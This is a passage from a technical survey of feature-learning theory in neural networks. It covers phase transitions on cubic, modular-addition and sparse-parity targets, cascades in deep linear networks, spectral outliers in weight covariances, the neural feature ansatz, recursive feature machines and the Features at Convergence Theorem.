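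The theory predicts a transition at u ≈ 30.2. Rubin and colleagues trained ensembles of 200 networks with Langevin dynamics, starting from N = 700, d = 150, P = 3,000 and v = 8. For these values, u reaches 30.2 at T ≈ 0.18. They then enlarged the networks and datasets without changing u, and the measured transition sharpened around T = 0.18. Above this temperature, the students learned the linear part of the target but almost none of the cubic part. Below it, the cubic part began to grow, and a small fraction of neurons had overlaps near ±1. The overlap histograms matched the theory better at larger sizes and differed from it most near the transition.

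A fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, because it does not single out the relevant function among roughly that many cubic functions. The network started learning it from 3,000 examples because the easily learned linear part had already drawn neurons towards w*, much as in a staircase target. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d rather than d³. They have not proved this, because their formulas depend on P and T mainly through the ratio P/T, and a large ratio can result from low noise rather than many examples.

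### Fourier features in modular addition

The second task is to add two numbers n and n′ modulo a prime p. The input has 2p coordinates, all zero except for ones at position n in the first half and position n′ in the second half. The network has p outputs, one for each possible answer, and its activation function is the square. The training set contains all p² pairs.

The initial kernel gives the same eigenvalue to all (p − 1)² waves that vary with both numbers. For p = 401, the target uses only 400 of these 160,000 waves. Regression with this kernel therefore needs on the order of p² examples, comparable to the size of the whole addition table.

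Symmetry explains why the network's features are waves. Adding constants to n and n′ only shifts the answer, so the kernel's modes are the waves exp[2πi(kn + k′n′)/p]. The target depends only on n + n′, so it contains only waves with k = k′. Multiplying n and n′ by the same constant turns one of these waves into another, and because p is prime, any nonzero frequency can be turned into any other this way. All the target's waves therefore have the same eigenvalue, and the network learns the same fraction m of each.

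Suppose a neuron's weights follow cos(2πkn/p + θ) on the first number and cos(2πkn′/p + θ′) on the second. Squaring their sum gives a cross term,

cos(2πk(n + n′)/p + θ + θ′) + cos(2πk(n − n′)/p + θ − θ′).

The first wave is a piece of the target, and neurons with other phases can cancel the second. The cross term requires the same frequency in both halves of the weights, so the gain depends on the product of their powers. If Φ is now the power at frequency k in each half, the function to minimise is

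s(Φ) = Φ − u(1 − m)²Φ² + (γ/3)Φ³, with u = 2vp²/(N²T²),

and p takes the place of d in the exponent. Since Φ is the square of an amplitude, this is the first-order example again, with second, fourth and sixth powers. The last term is an extra weight penalty of strength γ, which Rubin and colleagues chose to make the problem solvable. A more natural penalty on the sixth powers of individual weights gave qualitatively similar results in an approximate calculation.

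The two minima are equally deep when u(1 − m)² = √(4γ/3). With N = 1,000, p = 401, v = 0.002 and γ = 0.0001, this happens at T ≈ 0.24 if the network has learned nothing. Rubin and colleagues solved the full equations numerically and found three phases. Above T ≈ 0.227, all neurons fluctuate around zero. As T falls from 0.227 to 0.175, aligned and unaligned neurons coexist, and m rises from zero to about 0.3. The minima stay equally deep in this range only if the unlearned part, 1 − m, falls roughly in proportion to T. Below 0.175, unaligned neurons become exponentially rare.

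Rubin and colleagues predicted these temperatures from theory but did not measure them in trained networks, although they did so for the cubic target. The shape of the features has independent support, since Andrey Gromov had described cosine weights with freely chosen phases for the same architecture in 2023.

### The onset on sparse parity

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a real learning curve such a theory can predict. Their target is the product of k = 4 of the d = 35 inputs, each of which is +1 or −1, and their networks have 512 ReLU neurons in standard scaling. They average the loss over examples, so the relevant noise level is ν = T/P.

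The theory replaces the influence of all other neurons by the average output. If m is the learned fraction of the parity, it obeys

m = [(1 − m)/ν] · ⟨J(w)² / (1 + A(w)/(νN))⟩.

Here J(w) is the correlation between a neuron's activation and the target, and A(w) is the neuron's mean squared activation. The average is over a neuron distribution that depends on m. The factor 1 − m is the remaining error, which shrinks as the network learns and so weakens the pull on every neuron.

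To find the onset for unlimited data, take a neuron with weight α on each of the four relevant inputs and zero elsewhere. Then J = −α/4 and A = 2α², while the prior cost is dkα²/2. A small α starts to grow when the gain exceeds the cost, and the two are equal when

dkNν² + 2ν − 1/16 = 0.

The solution is ν ≈ 0.00092, or a noise amplitude √ν of 0.030. If all neurons take their most probable weights, m grows continuously from zero as ν falls below this value, reaching about 0.30 at ν = 0.000625. The transition in this idealised calculation is therefore continuous, unlike those in the cubic and modular examples.

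Göring and colleagues trained three networks for each combination of seven noise levels and ten training-set sizes between 10 and 10,000, for up to 7.5 million steps. At a noise level of √ν = 0.005, networks trained on 100 examples had not begun to learn the parity, but in networks trained on 1,000 examples, some neurons had aligned with it. Even with 10,000 examples, a rotation-invariant kernel would have an error of at least 0.65, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

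The simple mean-field theory roughly predicted the onset, but the error in the trained networks then fell much faster than the theory predicted. Göring and colleagues plot the errors as curves and heat maps but do not tabulate them, so readers can only estimate the size of this gap by eye.

### Input feature selection

The theory had apparently missed a small group of specialized neurons. In the trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons had become strongly correlated with the target, and these had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other 31. Such a small number is plausible because eight ReLU neurons can compute a 4-bit parity exactly if each neuron's weights on the four inputs have equal magnitude.

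Göring and colleagues call this concentration of weight "input feature selection" and propose that a feedback loop produces it. Neurons that happen to start better aligned receive larger gradients, which improve their alignment further. As these neurons reduce the error, the others receive a weaker signal, and weight decay dominates their updates. The simple theory draws every neuron from one distribution and couples them only through the average output. Göring, Mingard and colleagues argue in *Weight Anisotropy in Mean-Field Theory* that this theory tracks only first moments and therefore misses the difference between relevant and irrelevant coordinates.

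The scaling may also contribute to the error. The approximation that separates the neurons becomes exact for wide networks in mean-field scaling, but these networks used standard scaling.

The repair gives each input coordinate j its own precision ρⱼ, the inverse of the prior variance of the weights on that input. Statisticians call this automatic relevance determination. All neurons share the precisions, which obey

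ρⱼ = (α₀ + N/2) / (α₀/d + (N/2)⟨wⱼ²⟩).

The constant α₀ sets how strongly the precisions resist change. For N = 512, d = 35 and α₀ = 4, a mean squared weight of 1/35 gives the original precision of 35. If the mean squared weight on a relevant input doubles, its precision falls to about 18. This weakens the penalty on that input's weights, so they grow further and lower the precision again. Weights on irrelevant inputs stay small, so their penalty remains strong.

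With this change, the theory closely reproduced the position and sharpness of the transition on sparse parity and the low error after it. It also reproduced the unexpected finding that moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed. Göring and colleagues obtained similar agreement on a second task, learning a fourth-degree polynomial of one direction in an 18-dimensional input space from up to 75,000 examples.

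The precisions stand in for interactions between neurons, since the trained networks have a prior with the same variance for every input. The feedback in the formula describes how the equations converge to a solution, not how the network changes during training. The correction suits targets that depend on a few input coordinates, but it is less clear how it would help if the relevant directions were spread over all the inputs.

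In the ICML 2026 version, Göring and colleagues claim that the repaired theory provably breaks the curse of dimensionality, because its threshold depends on k, not d. In the 2025 proof, the critical ν is of order 1/√(dk) for the simple theory and 1/√k for the repaired one. Lowering the precision of the relevant inputs from 35 to 1, for example, raises the critical ν given by the onset equation from 0.00092 to 0.0051.

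However, the proof assumes unlimited data. It also assumes that, after a few rounds of solving the equations, the mean squared weights on relevant inputs already exceed those on irrelevant inputs by an amount that does not shrink with d. In high dimensions, this gap is large compared with the initial mean squared weights, which are only 1/d. The theorem shows that the repaired theory can amplify an existing preference for the relevant inputs, but not how a network finds them or how many examples that takes.

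### Scaling arguments

Solving self-consistency equations for every new architecture is laborious. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) instead uses scaling arguments to estimate how the required number of examples grows and which learning mechanism appears, leaving out the finer details.

A simple estimate of this kind works well for the parity network. Suppose some neurons have weights of size α on the four relevant inputs and readout weights of size a, with signs chosen so that their contributions add up. Each neuron adds aα/(4√N) to the learned fraction m, so the products aα must sum to 4m√N. These weights lower the log prior probability by a²/2 + dkα²/2 per neuron, which is at least aα√(dk). The whole pattern therefore lowers it by at least 4m√(Ndk), or about 1,070m for these networks.

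The gain in log-likelihood is (m − m²/2)/ν, which is close to m/ν when m is small. Learning becomes favourable when this exceeds the cost:

ν < 1/(4√(Ndk)) ≈ 0.00093.

This agrees with the 0.00092 from the mean-field calculation. The minimum penalty from the prior also doesn't depend on how many neurons are aligned, so the prior does not rule out a solution with only a few.

The estimate corresponds to a noise amplitude of 0.031, while the measured boundary between high and low error has a kink near 0.05. That is fairly close for such a short calculation, but the estimate fails at low noise. At √ν = 0.005 it predicts that networks learn the parity from any number of examples, but those trained on 100 examples did not. A network can fit so few labels in many other ways that have higher prior probability. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* acknowledges a similar weakness. Under mean-field scaling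 or with a vanishing ridge, overfitting can make its lower bound vacuous, and a better bound would have to include patterns that align with the target only on the training set. The method also lacks a general treatment of convolutional networks, transformers, and interacting features.

### A cascade in deep linear networks

Weight decay can produce similar transitions without any noise. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, study deep linear networks with several outputs and unlimited data. Their loss is

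⟨|Wx − y|²⟩ + λ Σₗ |W⁽ˡ⁾|²,

where W is the product of all the layers' weight matrices and λ is the strength of weight decay.

If the inputs have the identity as their covariance, the problem splits into singular directions, each of which links one input direction to one output direction. Let η be the strength of such a link in the target and t its strength in the network. With n weight matrices sharing the work equally, the loss for this link is, up to a constant,

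t² − 2ηt + nλt^(2/n).

With one hidden layer (n = 2), the minimum is at t = η − λ whenever λ is below η. As weight decay weakens, t grows smoothly from zero, so the transition is continuous, or second-order. With two hidden layers (n = 3), the lowest minimum jumps from t = 0 to t = η/2 when λ falls to (η/2)^(4/3). This jump makes the transition first-order, as it is for all deeper networks.

| Strength η in the target | Threshold λ, one hidden layer | Threshold λ, two hidden layers | Jump in t, two hidden layers |
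|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

As λ decreases, the best solution acquires singular directions one at a time, starting with the strongest. Ladewig and colleagues call this a cascade of phase transitions. The order parameters are the singular values of W, and the rank of W rises by one at each transition. Ladewig and colleagues also give numerical evidence that some of this behaviour extends to nonlinear networks.

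In the deeper networks, t = 0 remains a local minimum for every positive λ, because t^(2/3) rises more steeply than t near zero. Gradient flow that starts close enough to zero therefore stays there even when a solution with lower loss exists. Training can thus fail to reach the best solution on either side of a first-order transition.

### Phase transitions and training time

Grokking usually describes a change during training, but an equilibrium theory has no time variable. Rubin and colleagues also replace sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. Their calculations therefore predict an abrupt change in the features as P or T varies, but not the long interval in which a network fits its training set and fails on new examples. Rubin and colleagues do report that the cubic model groks when trained on a finite dataset,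 with the same feature learning.

A first-order transition could cause such a delay. If the neurons start near zero when the aligned minimum is already more probable, the noise must carry them over a barrier, which can take a long time. This explanation is plausible, but delayed generalisation has other possible causes. Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns the generalising solution more slowly than the memorising one, although the generalising solution is more efficient. Other researchers compare grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass and argue that it is not a phase transition.

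*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) argues that neither delayed generalisation nor a sharp reorganisation of the network shows whether a transition is continuous or first-order. It proposes varying the system size, measuring a property of the representation, and ruling out a smooth crossover before testing the transition's order. The cubic experiments meet part of this standard, since the change sharpened as the networks grew.

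The barrier can also trap a sampler in the worse solution during equilibrium experiments, as it did in the simulations of Barbier and colleagues. Ringel and colleagues also mention entropy barriers and slow diffusion among low-loss solutions as possible obstacles to equilibrium. Starting some runs from aligned weights and others from random ones would show whether both reach the same state.

Rubin et al. and Göring et al. measured their thresholds under Langevin training with injected noise and weight decay. Ordinary training usually uses small batches and stops far sooner, so its threshold may be different. The abrupt onset does not require equilibrium, since student neurons also specialise after a long plateau in online training. The plateau's length grows as a power of the network's size, whereas crossing a barrier of the form d·s(Φ) by noise alone would take time exponential in d.

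## Covariance of trained weights

In the sparse-parity networks of Göring and colleagues, training enlarged the weights on the four relevant inputs. Someone who didn't know the target could still detect this in the weight covariance WᵀW, whose entries are

(WᵀW)ⱼₖ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ Wᵢₖ.

Diagonal entry j of WᵀW is the total squared weight on input j. Off-diagonal entry (j, k) is large if many neurons weight inputs j and k together. The matrix also determines the distance between two inputs after W is applied, because |Wx − Wx′|² = (x − x′)ᵀWᵀW(x − x′). For images of 784 pixels, the matrix has about 308,000 distinct entries, however many neurons the layer contains. Permuting the neurons, or mixing them by a rotation, leaves the matrix unchanged.

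### A two-input example

Take a very wide linear network with two inputs, mean-field scaling and standard Gaussian initial weights. Before training, WᵀW/N is the identity matrix, since the weight vectors are spread evenly over all directions. Let the target be y = 2(x₁ + x₂), with independent inputs of variance one.

Only the direction b = (1, 1)/√2 matters for this target. Let M be the value of WᵀW/N along b, and let m be the average over neurons of the readout weight times the incoming weight along b. The output is m(x₁ + x₂)/2. The same calculation that gave the growth of the feature kernel along the labels shows that gradient flow keeps M² − m² at its initial value of one. The network fits the target when m = 4, so M ends at √17 ≈ 4.12.

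The diagonal entries of WᵀW/N are then 2.56 and the off-diagonal entries 1.56. The variance along the irrelevant direction (1, −1)/√2 is still 2.56 − 1.56 = 1. Training stretches a circular cloud of weight vectors into an ellipse about twice as long in the relevant direction as in the irrelevant one.

### One large gradient step

A learned direction is harder to see when there are many inputs. In an untrained layer with 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs, the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N already range from about 0.01 to 3.6 by chance. This continuous range is called the bulk of the spectrum, and its shape follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. A learned direction is visible in the spectrum only if training produces an eigenvalue outside the bulk.

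Ba and colleagues studied how a single gradient step can do this in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022). Take a two-layer network in standard scaling, average the loss over the P examples, and subtract the untrained network's output so that training starts from f = 0. A step of size η changes the weights of neuron i by

Δwᵢ = (η/√(Nd)) aᵢ (1/P) Σₚ yₚ σ′(hᵢ(xₚ)) xₚ.

The slope σ′ varies between neurons and examples, but its average is the first Hermite coefficient μ₁. Replacing σ′ by this average gives

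ΔW ≈ (ημ₁/√(Nd)) a bᵀ, with b = (1/P) Σₚ yₚ xₚ,

where a is the list of readout weights. Every row of this matrix points along b, so it has rank one. Such an addition to a random matrix is known as a spike. With Gaussian inputs and enough data, b is the linear part of the target. The rest of the step is spread over many directions, and in a large network with P and d of order N, its largest singular value is smaller by a factor of order √N. A target with no linear part, such as a parity, produces no useful spike of this kind.

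Suppose N = d, and write the spike's singular value as s√d. The singular values of the random matrix reach up to 2√d. If s is above one, the combined matrix has an outlier at

√d (s + 1/s).

If s is below one, the spike in the weights doesn't produce an outlier in the spectrum. Random matrix theorists call this threshold the BBP transition. Lauditi and colleagues derive the formula for the simpler case of a symmetric random matrix M₀ plus svvᵀ, where v has length one. An eigenvalue λ outside the bulk must satisfy sG(λ) = 1, where G(λ) = (λ − √(λ² − 4))/2 is the typical value of vᵀ(λI − M₀)⁻¹v. As λ increases from the edge of the bulk at λ = 2, G(λ) falls from one towards zero, so the equation has a solution, λ = s + 1/s, only when s is above one.

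The outlier's direction also only partly matches the spike, with a squared overlap of 1 − 1/s². At s = 1.1, the outlier is less than 1% beyond the edge and the squared overlap is 0.17. At s = 2, the outlier is 25% beyond the edge and the squared overlap is 0.75.

For a ReLU network with N = d = 1,000 and a unit vector b, s is η/2,000. A step of η = 4,000 gives s = 2 and makes the output b·x, so the network learns the whole linear part of the target in that one step. But each pre-activation shifts by only about 0.06 on a typical input. The weights can therefore have an outlier while the features barely change, because the weight change is concentrated in one of 1,000 input directions.

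A step about 16 times larger shifts the pre-activations by order one. Neuron i then computes σ(hᵢ + cᵢz), where z = b·x and cᵢ differs between neurons. A retrained readout can combine these neurons into nonlinear functions of z. After the smaller step, the shift adds little more than a linear function of z.

### Outliers during training

The formula for the outlier assumes that the spike is independent of the random matrix. This assumption holds for the first step but not for later ones, because the activations and gradients that produce the later updates depend on the initial weights.

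To account for this dependence, Lauditi and colleagues first solve the dynamical mean-field equations for training, then introduce a fictitious vector that evolves linearly under the trained weight covariance. The vector's projection onto the learned directions diverges at the outliers, which requires the determinant of a 4S × 4S matrix to be zero, where S is the number of spikes. Each example in each training step adds a spike, and the computation grows as S³.

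The predictions matched the largest eigenvalues of a tanh network with three hidden layers, which learned a quadratic function of one direction in a ten-dimensional input space. The bulk did not move, and stronger feature learning produced larger outliers. Solving the equations takes too much computation for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, so Lauditi and colleagues tested only the qualitative behavior there, and found that a few singular values left an otherwise stable bulk over thousands of steps.

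This picture did not hold in language modelling or on ImageNet, where the bulk shifted towards smaller values and grew a tail beyond its upper edge. A likely reason is that these tasks have many outputs. In a linear network, each output adds its own spike at every step, and a language model may have a vocabulary of about 50,000 and a width of only 768, which gives too many spikes for them to be outliers. Lauditi and colleagues reproduce a change in the bulk with a linear network whose number of outputs grows in proportion to its input dimension, but they solve this model only for one gradient step.

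### The neural feature ansatz

The spectrum shows how strongly training has stretched the input space but not why it stretched particular directions. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed an answer that needs only the function the network computes. They take the gradient ∇f(x) of the output with respect to the input and form the average gradient outer product,

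AGOP = (1/P) Σₚ ∇f(xₚ) ∇f(xₚ)ᵀ.

A diagonal entry, as *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains, is the mean squared gradient with respect to one input, so it measures how much the output reacts when that input changes slightly. An off-diagonal entry measures how similar the gradients with respect to two inputs are. The neural feature ansatz states that after training

WᵀW ∝ AGOPᵅ

for some power α. In a deeper layer, one takes the gradient with respect to that layer's input, as *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) spells out. The 2022 preprint has no power, which amounts to α = 1, while the version published in *Science* in 2024 proposes α = ½.

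Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on photographs of faces and compared the two matrices for the first layer. The correlation between their entries was 0.998 for detecting smiles, 0.993 for stubble, 0.991 for rosy cheeks and 0.970 for neckties. They also trained networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons on 121 tabular classification tasks, and the median correlations were above 0.85. Later experiments extended the comparison to convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers. Simon and colleagues list the ansatz among the simple empirical laws of deep learning, alongside neural scaling laws.

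The matrices can also show what a classifier relies on. In a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, the diagonal entries were large at the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.66% when Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced the lips in every test image with those of one person, but by 27.22%, to slightly above chance, when they replaced the eyes.

High correlations are less surprising than they look, because the chain rule already ties the two matrices together. The output depends on x only through Wx, so ∇f = Wᵀu, where u is the gradient with respect to the pre-activations. Hence

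AGOP = Wᵀ⟨uuᵀ⟩W.

Any input direction that the first layer's weights map to zero has zero weight in both matrices. The ansatz is therefore a claim about ⟨uuᵀ⟩, the covariance of the signals that reach the layer from above. If this covariance is proportional to the identity, α is one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that it is for a ReLU network with Gaussian inputs when the later layers are random and very wide. The theorem holds for any first-layer weights, including those of a network that has learned nothing.

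Random initial weights can also raise the correlation. In one experiment with a five-layer linear network, the two matrices had a cosine similarity of 0.915 before training. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reduced this effect on the tabular tasks by starting the first layer near zero and subtracting the initial weights before computing WᵀW. The trained matrices also correlated consistently better with the AGOP than with their initial values.

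Why training gives ⟨uuᵀ⟩ a suitable form still needs explaining. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) analyses how gradient descent produces the required alignment early in training, and gives an optimisation rule that strengthens it.

### The power in a balanced linear network

Deep linear networks allow an exact derivation, which Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extended from two weight matrices to any number. Take f(x) = W₂W₁x, with any factors of the width absorbed into the weights, and let D be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product W₂W₁. Gradient flow gives

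dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀD and dW₂/dt = −DW₁ᵀ.

It follows that W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ change at the same rate, so their difference never changes. If they start out equal, the network is balanced and stays balanced. The gradient of the output is the constant matrix W₂W₁, and therefore

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

So W₁ᵀW₁ is the square root of the AGOP. With n weight matrices, the same substitution repeated from the output downwards gives

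W₁ᵀW₁ = AGOP^(1/n).

The power depends on depth because the layers share the stretching equally. For a network with the two outputs 4x₁ and x₂, the AGOP has diagonal entries 16 and 1. The diagonal entries of W₁ᵀW₁ are then 4 and 1 with two weight matrices, but 2 and 1 with four. The first layer of a deep network can therefore emphasize relevant inputs much less than the whole network does.

Weight decay of strength λ balances an unbalanced network because it shrinks the difference between W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ as e^(−2λt). The five-layer network that started at a cosine similarity of 0.915 reached 1.000 by the end of training. The relation also held approximately under stochastic gradient descent, although deeper networks took longer to reach it.

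### Recursive feature machines

The AGOP is defined for any differentiable predictor, so one can use it to give feature learning to a method that has none. The recursive feature machine, or RFM, does this for kernel regression. Its kernel measures distance with an adjustable matrix M:

K_M(x, x′) = exp(−c √((x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′))),

where c is a positive constant. With M equal to the identity, this is the Laplace kernel. The algorithm alternates between two operations:

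1. Fit the training labels by regression with K_M.
2. Replace M by the AGOP of the fitted function, or by a power of it, and return to step 1.

If the fitted function hardly varies with some input variable, the next M gives that variable little weight. The kernel then treats examples that differ only in that variable as nearly the same, so each label carries information about more of the input space. The method doesn't need gradients with respect to a network's weights, so it doesn't use backpropagation.

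Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared RFMs with other methods on the 121 tabular tasks. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks on which a method reached at least 95% of the best method's accuracy.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tasks within 95% of the best |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37% | 85.96% |
| Laplace kernel | 83.76% | 74.38% |
| Tangent kernel | 82.70% | 68.60% |
| Random forest | 81.96% | 68.60% |
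| Neural network | 79.37% | 53.72% |

The RFMs took 40 minutes and the neural networks five hours on the same machine. The fixed Laplace kernel already beat the neural networks by 4.4 points, so learning M accounts for only 1.6 points of the RFM's six-point lead. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that a good kernel method works well on tabular data than that feature learning is important there.

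Sparse parity shows the benefit of learning M more clearly. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, trained RFMs on 4-bit parities of 50 inputs with 50,000 examples. There are 230,300 products of four inputs, so by the conservation law for learnability, the first round of regression can recover at most 22% of the target. Its squared error is therefore at least 0.61, compared with 1 for learning nothing. But the fitted function already varies most with the four relevant inputs, and within five rounds M was concentrated on them and the RFM had learned the task. The method probably cannot start unless the first fit captures some of the target.

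*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that RFMs also grok modular arithmetic, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues reproduced this for addition modulo 61. Training on half of the addition table eventually gave 100% accuracy on the other half. The learned M consisted of circulant blocks, in which each entry depends only on the difference between its row and column positions. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves, like the features in the modular-addition network of Rubin and colleagues. Since an RFM has no hidden neurons, delayed generalisation on this task doesn't require neurons to specialise.

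An RFM of this kind learns only one matrix, which acts on the raw inputs and corresponds to the first layer of a network. For 12 tasks on face photographs, the matrix's leading direction had a correlation above 0.99 with that of the trained first layer. The RFM has no counterpart to features that a deeper layer builds from other features.

### Where the ansatz fails

Tansley and colleagues give a small counterexample. The target is max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), with (x₁, x₂) distributed uniformly over the square [−1, 1]². Two ReLU neurons fit it exactly, one for each input, and then WᵀW is the identity. Each input affects the output half of the time, and both do so a quarter of the time, so the AGOP has diagonal entries of ½ and off-diagonal entries of ¼. No positive power of this matrix is diagonal, so the ansatz fails for every α > 0.

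Two matrices can be perfectly correlated without being proportional. With α = ½, their cosine similarity is 0.97, and their Pearson correlation, the measure Radhakrishnan and colleagues used, is exactly one because it ignores any constant added to all the entries. Such coincidences are less likely with larger matrices, but a high correlation is still weaker evidence than proportionality.

A network can also fit the target well without matching its AGOP. Suppose the target is x₂ + cos(100x₁)/10, the network computes only x₂, and x₁ is spread evenly between −π and π. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.1, but the target's squared gradient with respect to x₁ averages 50, while the network's is zero. The cosine similarity of the two AGOPs is therefore only 0.02. Conversely, adding a large constant to a network's output ruins its predictions without changing its AGOP.

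### Features at convergence

Boix-Adsera and colleagues replace the ansatz with a relation that they can prove. Suppose training with weight decay λ has come to rest. Let vₚ be the gradient of the loss on example p with respect to the layer's output Wxₚ. The weight decay must balance the average gradient:

λW = −(1/P) Σₚ vₚ xₚᵀ.

Multiply both sides by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀvₚ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, which for squared error is −Δₚ∇f(xₚ), with Δₚ = yₚ − f(xₚ). This gives

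WᵀW = (1/(λP)) Σₚ Δₚ ∇f(xₚ) xₚᵀ.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues call this the Features at Convergence Theorem, and the right-hand side the FACT matrix. The theorem follows from the same balance that makes a trained network equal to regression with its final tangent kernel. Unlike the AGOP, the FACT matrix weights each example's gradient by the remaining error on that example. The theorem applies to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and it has no exponent to choose.

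To separate the two relations, they constructed a dataset with the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. All but about one in 100,000 examples equal (1, 1, 0, 0), where the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so these two variables dominate the AGOP. But the network needs larger weights on x₃ and x₄, because their product has a coefficient 50 times as large. The FACT matrix reflects these larger weights because most of the remaining error is on the rare examples.

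| Comparison | AGOP | FACT |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with WᵀW on the constructed dataset | below 0.068 | 0.994 |
| Average accuracy of an RFM on 120 tabular tasks | 85.10% | 85.22% |

Without feature learning, the accuracy on the tabular tasks was 83.71%. The constructed dataset is deliberately extreme, and on ordinary data FACT and the AGOP are usually similar. For kernels that depend on inner products, both are sums of the same terms over pairs of examples, with slightly different weights. In an RFM trained on modular addition, the two sets of weights were almost proportional (R² = 0.987). At the end of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, fully connected networks generally agreed better with FACT than with the AGOP.

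FACT holds at every stationary point, including bad ones, so its near-perfect agreement mainly shows that training has converged. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end. The ansatz could more easily be wrong, because it implies that one can infer the first layer's covariance from the network's outputs alone, without its errors or weights.

### Random layers with a learned covariance

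Guth, Ménard, Rochette and Mallat (2024) proposed a model in which the covariance contains everything that matters about a layer, a property that neither relation implies or rules out. In their rainbow networks, each layer is random apart from a learned covariance. In the Gaussian case, one can draw a new neuron by multiplying a vector of independent standard Gaussian entries by the square root of that covariance.

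One can test this directly by measuring the covariances of a trained network, drawing new weights from them and checking the accuracy. In a deep network, the layers first have to be aligned, because the second layer's weights are tied to particular neurons in the first, and a newly drawn first layer has different neurons. If the first layer is wide, however, the original and redrawn versions have nearly the same kernel, so their activations differ approximately by a rotation. One can estimate this rotation by finding the one that best maps the old activations onto the new ones over a set of inputs. Applying it to the second layer's covariance expresses that covariance in terms of the new neurons. One can then draw the second layer's weights and repeat the procedure for each later layer.

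Good accuracy after resampling would show that the individual neurons were interchangeable. Poor accuracy could mean that the layer has too few neurons, since a layer of N neurons reproduces a covariance accurately only if the covariance is concentrated in far fewer than N directions. It could also occur because resampling discards correlations between neurons, such as those in the posterior of a Bayesian network in the proportional limit.

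The success of Göring and colleagues' repaired theory on sparse parity partly supports the same idea, because the theory gives each input its own weight variance, which amounts to a diagonal covariance.

### Alignment of activity, weights and gradients

Under the canonical representation hypothesis of Ziyin and colleagues (2025), training aligns three covariance matrices at each hidden layer: those of the activations, the weights applied to them, and the gradients with respect to the activations. Tansley and colleagues describe this work as a unifying framework in which variants of the neural feature ansatz follow from such alignments.

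A balanced linear network with two weight matrices and uncorrelated inputs of variance one gives an exact example. Its hidden activations have covariance W₁W₁ᵀ, which equals W₂ᵀW₂ by balance. The outer product of the output gradients with respect to these activations is also W₂ᵀW₂, so all three matrices are equal. With three weight matrices, the covariance of the first hidden layer's activations still equals W₂ᵀW₂, but the gradient matrix becomes (W₂ᵀW₂)². The three matrices then have the same eigenvectors but are no longer all proportional. Full alignment is generally impossible at the input, because training cannot change the covariance of the data.

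### Spectra and generalisation

If training changes the weights in a systematic way, their spectrum might predict test error without test data. Martin and Mahoney reported in 2020 that heavy-tailed spectra, in which the number of eigenvalues falls slowly with their size, predict trends in accuracy across large pre-trained networks. In the quadratic-activation models that Lauditi and colleagues review, the final spectrum has either a bulk with a few outliers or a heavy tail, depending on the target and the amount of data. The form of the spectrum is related to generalisation in these models, and a similar relation holds in a model of attention.

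These results depend on comparing networks trained in similar ways, because a spectrum contains no directions and so cannot determine test error in general. If the input directions of the two-input network are rotated so that it stretches (1, −1) instead of (1, 1), its eigenvalues remain 4.12 and 1, but it no longer fits the target. Eigenvalues alone do not determine the test error of kernel regression for the same reason.

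### What single neurons add

The full matrix WᵀW contains the directions, which is often enough information. If a layer's neurons are Gaussian and independent, the covariance determines the layer's kernel and therefore the test error of regression on the layer's activations. When the target depends on only a few input directions, the covariance also identifies them. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a target that varied along 5 of 20 input directions. The first layer's singular values reflected this at every depth they tried, and more accurately with more data.

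The covariance loses the rest of the neurons' distribution, which is why a student network can match its teacher's WᵀW without specialising.

Modular addition is a more extreme case. Suppose each neuron's weights follow a wave of the same frequency in both halves of the input, with all frequencies equally common and the phases independent. Summed over frequencies, the average product of the weights at two positions in the same half is proportional to (p − 1)/2 if the positions are equal and −½ if they are not. For positions in different halves, it is zero. When p = 401, the first value is 200, so WᵀW is almost a multiple of the identity, as it is on average for random weights. Every neuron has learned a feature, but the covariance barely reflects this, so drawing new Gaussian neurons from it would return the hidden layer to roughly its untrained state.

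## Covariance of hidden activity and the geometry of classes

The weight covariance describes how a layer weights its inputs. To describe what the layer computes, one has to look at its activations. Let A be the table whose entry Aᵢₚ is the activation of neuron i on training input p, and let Ã be the same table after subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs. The kernel compares the columns of A, and the activity covariance Γ compares the rows of Ã:

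K = AᵀA/N

Γ = ÃÃᵀ/P

K has one entry for every pair of inputs, and Γ has one for every pair of neurons. For 1,000 neurons and 60,000 images, K has 1.8 billion distinct entries and Γ has about 500,000.

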